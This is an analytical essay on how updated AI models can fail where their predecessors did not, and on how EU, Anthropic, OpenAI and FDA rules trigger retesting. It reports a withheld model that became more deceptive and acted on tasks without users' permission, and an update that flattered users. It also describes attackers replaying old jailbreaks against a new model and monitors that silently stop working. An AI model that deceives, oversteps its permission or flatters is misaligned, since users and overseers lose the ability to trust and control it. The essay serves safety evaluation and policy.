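A failure rate gives every failure the same weight. Suppose the old model fails 100 times, each time giving a vague hint that does one unit of harm. The new model gives 49 such hints and one set of working instructions for a weapon, which does 1,000 units. The failure rate has halved, but the expected harm has risen from 100 to 1,049. The successor's failures can also be less severe, as they were in GPT-5's answers on dangerous biology. Judging severity requires reading the new model's failures.

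The worst cases may also be missing from the old model's record. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an essay on controlling what advanced AI systems aim for, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue if it tried. A weak model with little access to other systems encounters few or no such situations. It may pass every test because it never had the opportunity to go rogue, and a more capable successor with wider access may be the first to get one. Developers can simulate these situations, but they can hardly offer a real opportunity as a test. The claim that safety has to hold on these inputs in particular rests on argument, and no flip rate supports or refutes it.

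Deliberate attackers raise the risk because they search for failures. An ordinary user of the new model in the example runs into a failure about once in 20,000 requests. An attacker who automates 20,000 random attempts has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 60,000 attempts the chance is 95%. Once the attacker finds a request that causes a failure, it can work every time, and the attacker can share it. Real attackers also do better than random guessing, as Mitra's automated search against Gemma 3 did.

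An update gives attackers a new opportunity. After a year of use, the developer has probably found and blocked many of the ways to make the old model misbehave, while attackers have kept the requests that failed. They can send all of those to the new model with almost no effort, and every safety negative flip among them is a successful attack. Positive flips don't offset these successes, because attackers stop using the requests that no longer work.

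Belrose and Pope don't regard jailbreaks, prompts that make a model ignore its safety training, as evidence that AI is hard to control. They write that jailbreaks "are themselves an AI control method". Marks objects that the developer wanted the model never to produce racist text, for example, whatever the input, and that the developer's control has failed if a little adversarial pressure makes the model do so. Another commenter defends the essay by arguing that a human is still in control of the model because a person carries out the jailbreak. That may be a fair answer to fears of an AI acting on its own. It doesn't help a developer deciding whether to release an update, because a jailbreak that works on the new model but not on the old one is a safety negative flip whoever is in control.

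### Monitors and habits fitted to the old model

Developers rarely rely on a model's behaviour alone. They add monitors, separate programs that check the model's inputs, outputs or internal signals and block or report anything suspicious. Over time, developers adjust these monitors to the model's actual failures.

Suppose that in the million-input example the developer has found all 100 of the old model's failures and written a filter that blocks those requests, so the old model and filter together have no failures. The developer then switches to the new model and keeps the filter. If the new model's 50 failures are all on other inputs, the filter blocks none of them, and the system goes from 0 unsafe answers per million requests to 50. A comparison of the two models without the filter would show only that failures fell from 100 to 50.

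Srivastava and colleagues' simulated blacklist of fake company names failed in much the same way when the text-recognition model that supplied its input became more accurate. The example suggests that safety monitors can fail this way too, but how often they do is unknown.

Experiments on other tasks suggest a further weakness in monitors that read a model's internal signals. Sheng and Lu could measure how far an update moved the model's internal representation of a text for only three of the five updates, because in the other two the old and new models represent text as lists of numbers of different lengths. Their word-by-word comparisons also need a shared vocabulary, which Llama 2 and Llama 3 don't have. In such cases, a monitor built to read the old model's internal signals would not fit the new model at all.

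Where the lengths do match, the monitor would still run, but its readings might be meaningless, just as embeddings from separately trained face-recognition models can't be usefully compared with each other. The operator of a search system notices at once when every search fails, but a broken monitor can go unnoticed because it may give the same all-clear as a working monitor that has found no problems. Fine-tuning the new model from the old one's weights probably keeps the internal signals more similar, so the risk should be greater for a model trained from scratch.

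If safety monitors behave like the signals that Sheng and Lu tested for predicting wrong answers, a developer also cannot choose a warning signal for one update and expect it to work for the next. Sheng and Lu suggest that developers could use a good signal to decide which high-stakes cases a human reviews, but the reviewer would then see only the cases that the signal flags.

Testers also adapt to a model, learning where it is weak and looking there first. Their attacks may then fail on its successor for reasons other than greater safety, as happened when Mitra tried attacks from other model generations on Gemma 3. A fresh inspection therefore needs new tests as well as a rerun of the old ones, and the monitor needs refitting on the new model's own outputs before the switch.

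Every update brings this extra work. Yan and colleagues wrote that developers updated trained models only sporadically, despite a steady stream of better ones, because an update risked breaking the software around the model. Developers of leading language models now release updates frequently, so anyone who runs a monitor on one has to refit it just as often.

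## How safety rules decide when an updated model must be tested again

Full testing of a powerful model takes weeks, so safety rules let developers skip some of it when an update changes little. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the US rules for medical software each have their own way of deciding which updates qualify.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model to make it better at ordinary programming. The developer then sends 10,000 harmful requests, 1,000 in each of ten categories, to both the old and new versions and counts the unsafe answers.

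| Requests | Old version, unsafe answers | New version, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers (1,000) | 20 | 110 |
| Nine other categories (9,000) | 180 | 90 |
| All (10,000) | 200 (2%) | 200 (2%) |

The average is the same, but at least 90 of the requests about breaking into computers must be safety negative flips. The new version refuses less often, but it has no more knowledge of the subject than the old one.

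### The EU code and "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models because these models could cause large-scale harm, which the act calls systemic risk. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet those duties. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

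Before releasing a model, a signatory has to identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them with tests and other evidence, and decide whether they are acceptable. It must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

A fine-tuned version normally counts as a version of the same model. The developer must repeat the full assessment before releasing it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds. One such ground in the code is further training that materially changes what the model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its propensities). A fall in refusals is a change in propensity, so the update in the example could qualify. But a developer who looked only at the 2% average would see no reason for a new assessment,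 and so would not run the tests that could reveal one. The code partly makes up for this by requiring lighter tests at set points during a model's life, and monitoring after release through channels such as user feedback and rewards for reporting faults.

A developer must always assess a successor that is a new model, but can claim that it is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed, called the safe reference model. The reference model must have passed the full assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office, or have been on the market before the code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and behaviour, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The code assumes that companies know enough about their own models.

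The developer then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk. The successor qualifies if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. On every relevant light-weight benchmark, the successor scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
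3. The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has grown.

The safety margin should be wide when there is uncertainty about the scores or the reference model. A high score on these benchmarks counts against a model because they mainly measure dangerous abilities.

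The comparison is stricter than one based on an overall average, because a better score on weapons can't make up for a worse one on cyberattacks. But each benchmark score is also an average, which can hide new failures, and no condition refers to the questions the reference model handled safely.

In the example, the outcome depends on the benchmark. The new version would pass a test of hacking skill, because its score would not change. It would fail a test that counted harmful answers to requests about breaking into computers, because the rate would rise from 2% to 11%. It would also fail the condition on known differences, provided that the developer had looked at the categories separately. If the 90 new failures were in a category outside the systemic risks, such as advice that harms only the person asking, the code would probably not apply to them.

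The status mostly saves the developer from outside scrutiny. A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to

- arrange tests by independent evaluators before release,
- give such evaluators free access to the model afterwards,
- publish a summary of its safety report, or
- update that report every six months, if the model qualifies for every systemic risk.

The developer still has to do its own assessment and justify the claim to the AI Office. The exemption therefore leaves out the people most likely to test something the developer overlooked. If the reference model no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

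A successor that has gone through the process can become the reference for the next one. Several small increases, each within the permitted margin, could then add up to a large one that no single comparison would show. The code does not require developers to compare a new model with the first one in the chain.

### Anthropic's capability trigger

Under version 3.4 (July 2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes its main safety analysis, called a Risk Report, every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when an internal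 model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed, and Anthropic then has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Neither case covers the example, because the new version is no more capable than the old one. The policy has no separate rule for fine-tuned versions or small updates, so the next Risk Report covers them if they are on the market. That report must include test results for each model, but Anthropic can analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. A report describes the models in use on a date up to 30 days before publication, so an update released just after that date might go about seven months without appearing in one.

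The policy also covers only catastrophic risks. Its table of thresholds includes chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in important positions, and automated research, but not breaking into computers. If the new failures concerned biological weapons instead, Anthropic's promise to maintain its protections would apply. Those protections include classifiers that block dangerous requests separately from the model's own refusals. Anthropic also promises to track noteworthy changes to the safeguards a Risk Report describes. Either promise might reveal the loss, but neither requires a comparison with the previous version's answers.

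Earlier versions of the policy had fixed triggers. Version 2 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements to a model following its main training. The six-month limit would eventually have required an assessment after a series of small updates, but the current capability test may not.

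Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses the company's experience with earlier models as one of four arguments that its models are very unlikely to have severe undetected misalignment. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic can do more than the policy requires. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep up.

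### OpenAI's thresholds and a successor it held back

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. The framework applies to a new or updated model that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers. It also applies to small updates and distilled models if their capabilities rise much more than expected. A change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, is covered if it means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

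The update in the example wouldn't trigger a new assessment, since its capabilities haven't risen. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, is a real case of the same gap, because flattery isn't a tracked capability. A developer who knew about the 90 new failures could argue that the old safeguards report no longer described the model, but the framework doesn't require the comparison that would reveal them.

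OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under EU and Californian rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will check at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or a new integration increases the risk. The EU code's trigger also includes changes in a model's propensities, which are the changes that matter in the example.

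OpenAI's practice has since become stricter than its 2025 framework, which it was rewriting in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI also now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

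These checks can catch an updated model that is worse than its predecessor in particular areas. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to ABC Color's *OpenAI no lanzará su nuevo modelo de IA por problemas de seguridad* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's Saachi Jain said the model had regressed from the previous version in two ways. It was more deceptive, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain added that a model made to follow its instructions too strictly may show too little initiative when it meets an obstacle.

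This case is similar to the example. OpenAI noticed the losses because it compared the versions area by area. A smaller loss in either area might not have stopped the release.

### Medical devices and changes agreed in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves with new data could therefore need a review for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan along with the device, and once the FDA has authorised both, it can make the planned changes without a new review.

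The FDA's guidance on these plans, which it issued in final form in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, describes three parts:

1. A description of the changes the maker intends to make, which must keep the device within its intended use.
2. A protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update. It fixes in advance the results that an update must achieve.
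3. An impact assessment, which compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers the combined effect of all the changes.

If an update fails the tests in the protocol, the maker shouldn't release it. For changes outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply and a new review may be necessary.

Suppose the software looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. It misses 200 of 10,000 cases both before and after an update, but its misses among children rise from 20 in 1,000 to 110. If the protocol only sets a limit for all patients combined, the update passes and reaches hospitals without FDA review, whereas a limit for each age group would make it fail. The guidance recommends test data that represent the intended patients, including relevant subgroups, so a reviewer has good reason to ask for limits by group. But the reviewer has to think of the right groups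 before any update exists, and Srivastava and colleagues' experiments with film reviews and misread characters showed how easily a developer can overlook a group for which the model gets worse.

Neither the law nor the guidance requires the maker to count negative flips, but the maker could set a limit on them in the protocol. If the limit were 0.5%, the update would fail even if the protocol didn't mention children, because at least 90 of the 10,000 cases, or 0.9%, were negative flips. Of the rules compared here, this one best suits such a limit, because the maker and the regulator agree on the tests beforehand.

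### The cost of testing everything again

Rule-makers exempt some updates from retesting mainly because careful testing takes time. Samwald and colleagues write that the effort should be proportionate to the risk and that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. They consider at least 20 business days suitable for most evaluations. A developer who released an update every month and tested each one that thoroughly would be testing almost constantly.

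Anthropic's first policy called for comprehensive tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that one round finished three days late and that the extra time produced better tests. The company then lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. A rule that required full retesting after every small update could make each test worse.

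OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that models now improve faster and without large new training runs, so the company has automated more of its testing to keep pace, alongside deeper studies by experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. For medical software, the FDA aims to decide on most applications for moderate-risk devices within 90 days of its own review time, so a maker that applied after retraining every quarter could spend most of the year waiting for a decision.

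These are good reasons not to repeat every test, but they don't explain why no rule requires a count of negative flips. In the example, the developer had already graded both versions on the same 10,000 requests to calculate the averages. Listing the flips would take a few lines of code, and people would have to read at most 200 answers. The developer does need to keep the old version's answers and, if the model samples its answers, rerun the flipped requests several times.

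The EU code nearly makes this possible for regulators too. A developer's report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples from the 10,000 requests would have only about a 4% chance of including any of the 90 flips. A full set of answers from both versions would reveal all 90, if the developer had tested both on the same requests.

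Requiring developers to list and explain negative flips would be better than banning them, since nearly every update causes some, including updates that make a model much safer. Developers could still release an update that fixed some failures and caused others, as long as they had checked where the new ones occurred.
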